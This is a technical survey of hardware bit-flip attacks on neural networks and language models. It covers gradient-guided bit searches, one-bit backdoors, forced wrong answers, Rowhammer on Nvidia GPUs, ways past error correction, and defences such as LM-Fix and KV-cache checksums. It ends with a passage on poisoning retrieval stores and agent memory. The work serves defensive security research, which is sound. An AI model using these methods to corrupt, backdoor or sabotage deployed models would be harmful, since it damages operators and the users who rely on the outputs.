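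An exponent of eight 1s stands for infinity if F is zero and for "not a number" otherwise. The exponent of 1.5 is 01111111, so flipping its top bit produces "not a number". *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example but mistakenly gives the result as about 3.1 × 10^38. "Not a number" tends to spread to every calculation that uses it, so it often causes a crash or obviously nonsensical output.

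Quantised models often store weights as 8-bit integers and multiply them by a shared scale. The top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 5 represents a weight of 0.05. Flipping its top bit changes the integer to −123 and the weight to −1.23.

| Format | Weight | Bit flipped | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
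| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | Top bit | −1.23 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | Lowest bit | 0.04 |

BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but shortens the fraction, so a flip can change a weight by as much as in the 32-bit format. Storing weights as integers limits the change. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, scale the weights so that the largest in each table is 127 steps from zero. A flip can then move a weight by at most 128 steps, about the size of that largest weight.

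### Finding the harmful bits

An attacker usually searches for harmful bits on their own copy of the model. Testing every bit separately would take far too long, so they start with an estimate based on gradients:

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

The loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. If a weight has a gradient of 2 and a flip would raise it by 0.5, the loss should rise by about 1. The loss is more sensitive to a weight with a gradient of 10, but a flip that raises that weight by only 0.01 should add just 0.1 to the loss.

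Rakin, He and Fan turned this idea into a search method for quantised models in 2019. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, describe how it works:

1. In each layer, rank the bits, flip the most promising, measure the loss and restore the original value.
2. Compare the layers and keep the flip that did the most damage.
3. Repeat on the damaged model if more flips are needed.

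Gradient-based ranking is less reliable when a flip changes a weight enormously, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, and the loss may behave quite differently far away. Levy and colleagues' formula treats a bit as if it could change smoothly from 0 to 1. For the top exponent bit, it gives an estimated change of about 89 times the weight, whereas the real flip multiplies the weight by 3.4 × 10^38. The formula can help an attacker choose which bits to try, but not predict how much damage they will do.

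The ranking still worked surprisingly well for single flips. On handwritten digits, Levy and colleagues cut a small network's accuracy by an average of 87% of its original value with one flip, compared with 88% when they tried the top exponent bit of every weight. Combinations were harder to predict. Flipping the 35 bits that did the most damage individually cut accuracy by 97%, but flipping the worst 140 cut it by only 89%, probably because some of the effects counteracted each other. After one of these huge changes, the gradients of the other weights also fell to zero, leaving nothing to guide a search for the next bit.

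Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, avoid huge changes by considering only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. They score each weight as follows:

score = |gradient| × largest allowed change

If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the attacker can't turn 0.5 into 32,768 but can turn it into −0.5. This limit avoids many crashes, and a simple check for weights outside the normal range won't detect the flip. The search also skips weights whose gradients are too small to produce a top score. It calculated only 15,569 scores for Qwen3-14B, which has 14.8 billion weights. It then tested the best 100 candidates one by one, and the whole search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

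### Making a model collapse

*One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) distinguishes three aims of bit-flip attacks: reducing a model's accuracy to random guessing, planting a backdoor, and causing errors on particular ordinary inputs. Rakin, He and Fan's original attack had the first aim. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, about what guessing among 1,000 categories would give.

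Language models at first seemed more resistant to bit flips. In one early test that *SBFA* cites, a small Qwen model still had 94% accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative after 500 of its sign bits were flipped. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one well-chosen flip.

They then attacked seven newer models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, changing the bits in software. In BF16, the models initially scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and one flip reduced every score to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving valid answers. These are the attack's best results from three runs, measured on only 100 questions. The damage also carried over to other tasks. Flips chosen using MMLU reduced two models' scores on school mathematics to zero.

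That method requires the model's exact weights, but *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows only the victim's architecture and has a public model of the same design. Its method doesn't use gradients. It runs ordinary text through the public model and finds the layer where the spread of activations, the numbers passed between layers, changes most. In that layer, it looks for large weights that receive large inputs, then tests flipping their top bits.

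In 4-bit models, this attack reduced Llama-2-7B to roughly the level of guessing on MMLU with one flip. The same drop took three flips in DeepSeek-7B, 12 in Llama-2-13B and 24 in Mistral-7B. In 8-bit models, the attack never needed more than 16 flips. Almalky and colleagues report no test on physical memory.

Wang, Larson and colleagues later compared several search methods by flipping each method's 64 chosen bits one at a time, again in software. With the *Invisible Hands* method, only one of the 64 bits cut accuracy by at least half in 8-bit versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and none did in Gemma-2-2B. By contrast, 62 of the 64 bits chosen by an older method cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half. An attacker using the *Invisible Hands* method can still test all 64 bits on a public copy of the model and use the most damaging one.

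The same comparison supports the idea that a public model can reveal another model's weak points. Wang, Larson and colleagues flipped bits at the same positions in models built from these language models to answer questions about images. Further training can change such models' weights, but between 62 and 63 of the 64 bits chosen by the older method still cut the accuracy of the Mistral-based models by at least half.

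Accuracy doesn't always reveal the damage. Some flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the questions while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. An operator could also check whether one answer has suddenly become much more common.

### Causing a chosen error

In *TFL* (2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan adapted their *SBFA* method to make a model give a specific wrong answer. They targeted two questions: who was the first US president, and what is the highest mountain? They searched for flips that made wrong answers such as "William Henry Harrison" and "Mount Chimborazo" more likely. They also measured how much each candidate flip harmed unrelated tasks, and preferred flips that did little harm.

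Both wrong answers appeared after three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. After the attack, the 8-bit Qwen model scored 81% on school mathematics and 48% on trivia. *TFL* gives no scores from before the attack, so it isn't clear how much ability the model lost.

Plausible errors were easier to cause. One flip made Qwen3-8B name Harrison, a real president, but making it answer "Sakiko" took eight flips and did more harm to its other abilities. The check on unrelated tasks also mattered. A search of the whole DeepSeek model without this check failed after 50 flips and left the model with 4% accuracy in mathematics. With the check, the search succeeded after nine flips and left the model with 62% accuracy.

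Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan describe using Rowhammer to flip the bits on a computer with DDR3, an older type of memory, but they give no separate success rate for that step. An attacker who has chosen the right bits may still be unable to flip them. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a study in which only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable, so the chosen bits are rarely ones that Rowhammer can change.

Almalky and colleagues also tried to steer multiple-choice answers towards option C. When they had access to the test questions, they reported success rates of 90% to 100% after two to ten flips, depending on the model.

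*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, published in August 2026, aims at a different error: a reply that doesn't stop. It targets mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts. For each token, an internal router, which has nothing to do with an API router, selects a few experts to do the work. Lin, Zheng and colleagues looked for experts that are much more active when the model ends its reply than at other times:

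score = share of final tokens using the expert − share of other tokens using it

They then flipped bits in the router's weights so that it would select these experts less often. Without them, the model tends to keep writing until it reaches the length limit, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

The table shows results for sorting news articles, with three flips per expert and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

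| Model | Flips | Average increase in reply length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 6 | 202% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Mixtral | 111 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 6 | 526% | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 48 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18 | 38,400% | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |

The percentages are so high partly because normal replies are only a few words long. The attack on Mixtral is probably the most worrying, since the model still sorts news with about the same accuracy as before. DeepSeek's replies grew much more, but its accuracy collapsed, which users would probably notice.

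Lin, Zheng and colleagues changed all these bits in software. Their headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off without flipping any bits. For a fourth model, GPT-OSS, every bit-flip result is identical to the result of switching experts off, so the bit-flip results for that model add little independent evidence.

### Planting a backdoor

*TBT* (2019) describes itself as the first attack to plant a backdoor in a deployed model by flipping a small number of bits. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, found that such attacks, which researchers had only simulated in software, often made unrealistic assumptions about hardware. They then planted a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping bits in real memory.

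Needing to flip several bits at once was still a serious obstacle. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number to one with an attack called OneFlip. Earlier methods often searched for many bits that would work together. OneFlip first chooses a suitable weight, then designs a trigger to fit it. On average across four sets of images, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06%.

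OneFlip works on full-precision image models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a similar attack on quantised models, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no measurable average loss of accuracy. Using 8-bit weights therefore doesn't rule out a one-bit backdoor.

Researchers have since extended bit-flip attacks to models that take actions. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants backdoors in robot-control models so that they fail at their task when a chosen object is in view. The attack worked in 90.22% to 100% of cases and lowered success on normal tasks by at most 1.5 percentage points. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that recommends Adidas sellers whenever "Adidas" appears in a list from another service, even if the user didn't type it.

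*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists studies that used Rowhammer on physical hardware to reduce a network's accuracy, to plant a backdoor by flipping one bit, and to remove a language model's safety limits.

### Why a few weights matter so much

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) shows that some bits are much more dangerous to flip than others. In each of 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, the experimenters flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but failed badly in 26. When they replayed flips from some of the failed trials one at a time, they found bits that could each cause the failure alone.

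One flipped bit can have a large effect, probably mainly because some activations are far larger than others. A layer multiplies each input by a weight, so changing the weight by 1 changes the result by 1 if the input is 1, but by 500 if the input is 500. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. A language model also uses its earlier output as input, so a few wrong tokens at the start can spoil the rest of a reply.

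Dangerous bits cluster together. In Llama-3.1-8B, *SBFA* found many of them in one part of an early layer. Protecting that part alone would not stop the attack, because when Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan excluded it from the search, they still found 18 single flips that ruined the model, mostly in the neighbouring layer. Similarly, when they protected the last layer of Qwen3-8B in *TFL*, the attack still worked, though the number of flips it needed rose from four to five in BF16 and from three to 17 in the 8-bit version.

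### What number format and model size change

Smaller number formats reduce the danger but don't remove it. In *SBFA*, each of the seven models had between 8 and 53 bits, among the 100 best candidates in BF16, that could individually push MMLU accuracy below guessing. When the attacker could flip only bits in 8-bit weights, no model had more than two such bits. This fits Breier and colleagues' finding that electromagnetic pulses did less harm to the larger 8-bit image classifiers than to floating-point ones.

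However, an "8-bit" language model often keeps a small share of its weights in floating point because they take up little memory. In Gemma3-12B, a search of the 8-bit weights found no single bit flip that pushed the model's MMLU score below random guessing. When the search included the floating-point weights, it found 22. An operator who wants the protection of a narrow format should check which weights use it.

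Larger models seem to withstand widespread damage better. Yan and colleagues report that after 5,000 bit flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8%, while one with 70 billion had 58.4%. They don't explain how they chose the bits for this test, which makes the figures hard to apply to a particular attack.

Larger models were not clearly better protected against one carefully chosen flip, at least up to 14 billion weights. The Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights had 53, 15, 38 and 40 dangerous bits respectively among their top 100 candidates. Design and training may matter more than size. Wang, Larson and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, the smallest language model in their comparison, was the hardest to damage. They suspect this is because its activations contain fewer extreme values, but they haven't tested it.

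## Causing and catching bit flips in real memory

Most of the bit-flip experiments described so far changed the chosen bits in software. An attacker on a real machine normally can't write to another program's memory, so they have to make the hardware flip the bits. Rowhammer does this by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows of memory, which an ordinary program can do without administrator rights.

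### How repeated access flips a bit

Working memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. The chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. The charge leaks away over time, so the chip refreshes each row, typically every 64 milliseconds in ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a refresh interval of about 23 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

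Opening a row makes the cells in nearby rows leak charge slightly faster. One access does no harm, but thousands between two refreshes can drain a weak cell until it reads as the opposite value. The next refresh then preserves the wrong value. The most sensitive cells on the A6000 flipped after a neighbouring row had opened about 12,300 times. A weak cell generally flips in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

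Many memory chips have a built-in defence. They detect rows that programs open unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many other rows as decoys.

The attacker has to run a program on the machine that holds the model, and the program's data must sit close to the victim's in memory. This can happen in the cloud when several customers take turns on one GPU and their data all stays in its memory. The attacker first tests their own share of the memory for weak cells, then releases the part that contains one, so that the victim's software may store its weights there. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model has no such program on the machine. However, Tol and colleagues point out that researchers have flipped bits in ordinary computer memory with code in a web page, and even with network packets.

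### From eight flips to tens of thousands

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours searching each of four banks, which are sections of a memory chip, and found eight bit flips in total.

Two other groups followed in 2026 with GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, the records of which memory each program may use, so that the attacker's program can reach other programs' memory. In Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), Andrew Kwong, one of GDDRHammer's developers, explains that an attacker can then read and change all of the main processor's memory. This works only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off.

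*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, removed that condition. It took over a computer with its IOMMU on by exploiting flaws in Nvidia's driver, the software through which the computer controls the card. In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) greatly increased the number of flips by concentrating on the rows next to the target. Earlier GPU attacks had spent about as much effort on each distracting row as on those rows.

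| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, without error correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Flip rates are more informative than totals, which depend on how much memory was searched. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 202 flips for GeForge on an A6000, compared with eight for GPUHammer. The two rates are almost the same, so GeForge's developers must have searched much more memory. They also found 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

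When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. The headline figure of up to 23,500 times compares GPUThor's result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000, finding a useful flip and taking over the computer took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and about a minute with GPUThor's. Even on the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped, so an attacker still can't freely choose which bits to flip.

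### Damaged weights and damaged code

GPUHammer's few bit flips were enough to ruin image classifiers. Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight weak cells on five models with 16-bit weights, shifting the model in memory so that each attempt hit a different weight. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, where a flip does the most harm. In the most damaging of 50 attempts, a single flip there cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% or less, and the other four models' accuracy to 0.12% or less. With one of these cells, eight attempts were enough on average. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

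The same search found no cell that lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the bit flips did not seriously damage models in that format. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one.

GPUBreach can do the same kind of damage without changing the weights. Once the attacker's program can write anywhere in GPU memory, it can alter the code that does the calculations. Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in Nvidia's matrix arithmetic library, a branch instruction that decides what the processor does next. This cut the accuracy of five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models still returned valid categories, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

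The library contained 5,436 candidates for that instruction. In 24 hours, 1,000 random attempts found none that harmed every model, but a systematic search found one in less than two hours. Because many models use the same library, an attacker can prepare this change without knowing which model the victim runs. A checksum of the weights wouldn't detect it, and Lin and colleagues note that users normally can't inspect the code in GPU memory.

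### How error correction works and fails

All the flips in the table occurred with error-correcting code (ECC) off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so that the memory can repair or report some flips. It takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. At least two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

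A toy code with eight stored bits shows the principle. Each bit has a label: 0001, 0010, 0100, 0111, 1000, 1011, 1101 or 1110. The memory combines labels digit by digit, writing 0 where two digits are equal and 1 where they differ. When it saves data, it sets the check bits so that the labels of all the stored 1s combine to 0000. If bits flip later, combining the labels of the stored 1s again gives the same result as combining the labels of the flipped bits.

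| Labels of the flipped bits | Result | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 0111 | 0111 | Restores the bit with that label |
| 0111 and 1011 | 1100 | Finds no bit with that label and reports an error it can't repair |
| 0111, 1011 and 1101 | 0001 | "Repairs" a fourth bit that was correct and treats the data as valid |

Nvidia doesn't publish the error-correcting code its cards use, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that it protects each block of 16 bytes separately. One flip in a block is therefore harmless, two cause an error report, and three can pass as valid data.

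In tests of four banks on each of the four cards with ECC off, GPUThor flipped two bits in each of 387 blocks and three bits in each of two others. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The researchers could test GPUThor with ECC on only the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't let customers turn ECC on. The attack caused 94 errors that ECC reported but couldn't repair, and one that it changed to the wrong value without reporting a problem. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes takeovers with ECC on for all four cards, which goes beyond what the researchers tested.

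An unrepairable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The A6000 crashed about once an hour under attack, and at that rate a cloud operator would lose roughly 5.5 hours of service a day. After more than eight such errors in one bank, the card reports itself as defective. The attack reached that point in less than 18 hours.

A crash is usually better for the victim than a silently altered weight, but it can come too late. Programs can keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds after the error. With the IOMMU off, Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond of that time to take over the computer. The silent error let them take it over even with the IOMMU on. Preparing these attacks took about four days, so ECC still slows an attacker down considerably.

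### Which hardware is vulnerable

The largest AI data centres mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a model in this kind of GPU memory. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor caused none on an A30 with HBM2. GPUThor also failed on several cards without HBM, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

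These results don't prove that the cards are safe. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte on each of the additional cards, using patterns they had developed for the vulnerable ones. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips with laboratory equipment, which suggests that the memory isn't immune. Newer types, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, have error correction inside the chip that can repair a single flip before anyone sees it, so a test that finds no flips may be missing weak cells. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's security notice lists GPUs from four generations as possibly affected.

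None of the papers on GPU attacks describes one outside the laboratory. In August, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, sent its members Nvidia's guidance on GPUThor and noted that the attack had no CVE, the usual identifier for a specific security flaw. An attack on a deployed model could go unrecognised, because a crash looks like a hardware fault and a restart usually restores the weights.

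There is no software patch for the memory itself. The Next Web reports that Nvidia advises owners to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. Cloud operators can also avoid sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. This protects a customer's weights from other customers' programs, but not from a malicious package the customer has installed. GPUThor's code was due for release on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack easier to repeat.

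### When the planned bits can't flip

A computer allocates memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. To change the 5,000th bit of a page of weights from 0 to 1, an attacker needs a page of physical memory whose 5,000th cell is weak and flips in that direction.

If 0.05% of cells can flip, and half of those flip in the needed direction, a random page is suitable with probability 0.00025. With 10,000 pages to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is

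1 − (1 − 0.00025)^10,000 ≈ 92%

If the attack needs two particular bits in the same page, the probability for each page is 0.00025 squared, and the chance of finding a suitable page falls to

1 − (1 − 0.00025²)^10,000 ≈ 0.06%

Flipping two bits is much easier when they are in different pages. The attacker has a 92% chance of finding a suitable place for each bit, and about an 84% chance of finding places for both. A practical attack should therefore spread its flips across pages, but many theoretical designs put them close together.

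The 0.05% comes from *ROBBIN*, which cites Tol and colleagues. Their own measurement on a DDR3 module was slightly lower, at 0.036%. They estimated a 3% chance of finding a page with two required bits in 128 megabytes of memory, but they assumed 34 weak cells per page. The average in that memory was only about 12, so the real chance was probably well below 1%. They looked for such pages and found none.

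Tol and colleagues also tested an earlier backdoor design that ignores this limit. It called for 44 flips in a small image classifier, all in a single page. The trigger worked 95.43% of the time in simulation, but only one of the 44 flips was possible in the memory they used, and the success rate fell to 4.71%.

Their own design allowed only one flip per page, with the trigger adjusted to fit that limit. It needed ten flips, all of which were possible in the memory. On the real machine, the trigger worked 92.67% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. A larger model, ResNet-50, was much harder to attack because the design needed 1,475 flips.

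### ROBBIN plans around the device

Even a backdoor that needs only one flip can go wrong, because hammering a row may flip every weak cell in it, including cells the attacker would rather leave alone. ROBBIN accounts for all these flips from the start:

1. Test the victim machine's memory and record which cells flip in each page, and in which direction.
2. Estimate how much each bit in the model's weights would help the backdoor if it flipped.
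3. For each page of weights, score every available memory page by adding up the estimates for all the bits that would flip there.
4. Run the model with the flips from each of the 20 best-scoring memory pages. Choose the one that most improves the backdoor without lowering normal accuracy too far.
5. Continue with the next page of weights until the backdoor works often enough.

On three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, ROBBIN's triggers worked at least about 90% of the time on two small image classifiers. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% for the original models.

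OneFlip, the one-bit attack that reached 99.6% in its developers' tests, did much worse on some of these modules. On the module with the most weak pages, its trigger worked 66.7% of the time on ResNet-20, and the model's normal accuracy fell to 64.2% because the unintended flips had damaged other weights. ROBBIN used between 70 and 434 flips on the 8-bit models rather than one, but its attack is achievable on this hardware.

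However, ROBBIN's success rates overstate the effect of the flips. Its trigger is a patch covering about a tenth of the image, and on ResNet-20 the patch alone produced the attacker's answer 62% of the time for the 8-bit model and 49% for the 32-bit model. On the same module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

The attacker also has to study the particular memory module that the victim will use, because even two modules of the same type have different weak cells. A cloud provider that regularly moves models between machines would make the attacker's records of those cells much less useful.

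A defender can use the same kind of record to keep weights out of weak pages. On one module, this brought ResNet-20's accuracy back to 91% and reduced the trigger's success to that of the patch alone. But between 7.1% and 60.9% of pages contained weak cells, depending on the module, so avoiding them all can rule out much of the memory. Avoiding only the pages with the most weak cells would leave more memory usable, but might also leave enough weak cells for an attack.

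### Checksums and memory-error counts

The most direct way to catch a flip is to calculate a checksum of the weights in working memory and compare it with a trusted value. This detects a change to even the least important bit. However, the computer has to read every weight for each check, and the checksum misses changes to the code, such as GPUBreach's.

Restarting the model usually destroys the evidence, as with other changes confined to working memory, but it doesn't always repair the model. Operating systems often keep recently used files in memory, and Tol and colleagues found that the system could go on supplying the altered copy after a restart. The operator therefore has to make sure that the reloaded weights come from the disk.

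Memory with ECC also counts the errors it has repaired, and a sudden rise in the count may reveal an attack in progress. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter on Nvidia's cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. An attacker's ordinary program can read the counter too, but slowly. To find weak cells faster with ECC on, the researchers timed their program, which took longer to finish when the memory had repaired an error.

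### Test inputs and LM-Fix

An operator can instead run a fixed input through the model and compare the result with one recorded when the model was known to be sound. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It compares the numbers the model uses to choose a word, rather than the word itself, because many flips would leave the word unchanged. Any difference in the numbers counts as a fault.

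They flipped single random bits in software, 500,000 times for each of ten models. A longer test input caught more of the flips but took more time. The overhead figures are for a test after every reply of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
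| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The ranges cover all ten models. Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend 200 tokens and report a detection rate above 94% in their summary, but four of the ten models fell short of that and a fifth, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, reached only 91.1%.

The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on the models' predictions. To catch them, the operator would have to change the input, because a sound setup gives the same result every time the same test is repeated. The comparison also depends on doing the calculation exactly the same way, since different hardware may round numbers differently and cause a false alarm.

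Attackers choose bits that matter, so their flips should be easier to detect than random ones. LM-Fix caught every tested version of two attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to remove a model's safety limits. Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test backdoors, which may be harder to catch because they are designed to leave ordinary results almost unchanged. A test input would probably reveal GPUBreach's code change, since it would run through the changed code.

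### What a check between two requests can miss

LM-Fix can run its test after the model has written a reply but before the user receives it. This catches a detectable flip from before or during the writing, provided the wrong value is still in memory. It can miss a brief calculation error that is gone before the test starts.

Testing at intervals takes fewer resources but lets some bad replies through. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 20,000 requests a day and the company hosting it runs a test every five minutes. About 70 requests arrive between tests, so a harmful flip at a random moment would affect about 35 replies on average before the next test could catch it.

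Tahmasivand and colleagues considered longer intervals acceptable because Rowhammer was slow, citing GPUHammer's 30 hours per bank. GPUThor has weakened that argument by producing about one flip a second on the A5000. An attacker can also look for weak cells before the victim's model is in memory.

An attacker with GPUBreach's access could change a weight for one request and restore it before the next test, so even a complete checksum would match. They could also overwrite the recorded result if it were in the same GPU's memory. The operator should keep that record elsewhere, though this wouldn't reveal a change the attacker had already undone.

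### Repairing the weights

Once a test fails, the operator can reload the model or repair the damaged weights. LM-Fix first clears temporary copies of the data and tests again, in case the fault was only in those copies. If the test still fails, the program compares each layer's output with a stored result to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to particular rows and columns of that layer's weights. It then solves a set of linear equations to recover the original values, treating the weights as whole numbers so that rounding doesn't introduce new errors.

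LM-Fix's repair can restore up to 50 weights per layer and was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The stored data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model. After the repair, LM-Fix answers the user's request again with the restored weights.

Repair doesn't remove the weak cell, so an attacker who is still on the machine can flip the same bit again. LM-Fix alerts an administrator if faults keep returning. The operator then needs to move the model to different memory, preferably on another machine, and find out which program caused the flips.

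## Altering caches and stored memories

An attacker can also change a model's answers by altering its KV cache, the documents that the software fetches, or the notes that many assistants keep between sessions (agent memory). A checksum of the weights won't detect any of these changes. An attacker has to tamper with the server's memory to alter the KV cache. Documents and notes are easier to reach because the system adds to them in normal use and may take in text from strangers.

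### A damaged block in a shared cache

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, usually the system prompt. vLLM processes this text once, stores the results in blocks of typically 16 tokens, and reuses the blocks for later requests. A request can use a block only if its text matches exactly from the beginning through the end of that block. The server keeps a single copy of each block in GPU memory. If a bit in that copy flips, every request with the same opening, and no other, reads the wrong value.

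Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured the effect of bit flips on two models with eight billion weights. They simulated the flips in software and assumed that an attacker could choose any bit. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to flip bits in a chosen shared block, although the CacheTrap attack used GPUHammer's method on the short-lived cache of a single request.

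In 120 trials, requests with a different opening produced exactly the same output as before the flip. Among requests that shared the damaged block, flipping the lowest fraction bit changed about 20% of replies, and flipping the top exponent bit changed about 92%. Flipping the top exponent bit usually produced repetitive nonsense, which an operator could easily detect. But across 13 of the 16 bit positions, the output collapsed in only one of 1,950 trials.

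The output usually looks normal because a small error in the cache only slightly shifts the probabilities of the next words. At some point the model picks a different word and continues sensibly from there. In one example, it suggested labelling an atom "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium". Yamamoto and Matsuura counted any change of wording, so many of the altered replies were probably just as good as the originals. They didn't try to steer the model towards a particular false answer.

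The damage builds up because vLLM never rewrites a finished block and keeps popular blocks in the cache:

altered replies ≈ N × c

N is the number of requests that use the block, and c is the share of replies that change. In runs of 100 consecutive requests, c stayed roughly constant, at about 50% for a flipped sign bit. If the bank's assistant handled 20,000 requests a day with the same system prompt, that flip would alter about 10,000 replies a day until the server dropped the block.

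Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum for each block. The server calculates it when the block is complete, checks it each time the block is reused, and recomputes the block if the checksum doesn't match. The check caught all 120 simulated flips with no false alarms. It didn't measurably slow the model, which produced 13.8 tokens a second with the check and 13.7 without.

That speed test handled one request at a time on a computer whose main processor and GPU share memory. On a server with a separate graphics card, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block off the card. A system prompt of 1,600 tokens fills 100 blocks, so every request would require copying about 225 megabytes. The check can also miss a flip just after the comparison, though it would catch the error at the next reuse.

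vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. That seems reasonable while nobody can hit a chosen block, but an accidental memory fault could do the same damage.

### How planted text reaches an answer

A document store is a collection that the software searches for material relevant to a question, such as the bank's fee tables and policies. Planted text has to pass through the same steps there as in agent memory: the system writes it to storage, keeps it, retrieves it for a later request, and the model then acts on it. The attacker's overall chance of success is

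P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

A defence that makes any one of these very small stops most attacks.

For retrieval, many systems convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then select the entries most similar to the question:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for the question and the entry, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. An attacker who can guess what people will ask can therefore word an entry to resemble those questions without seeing the store.

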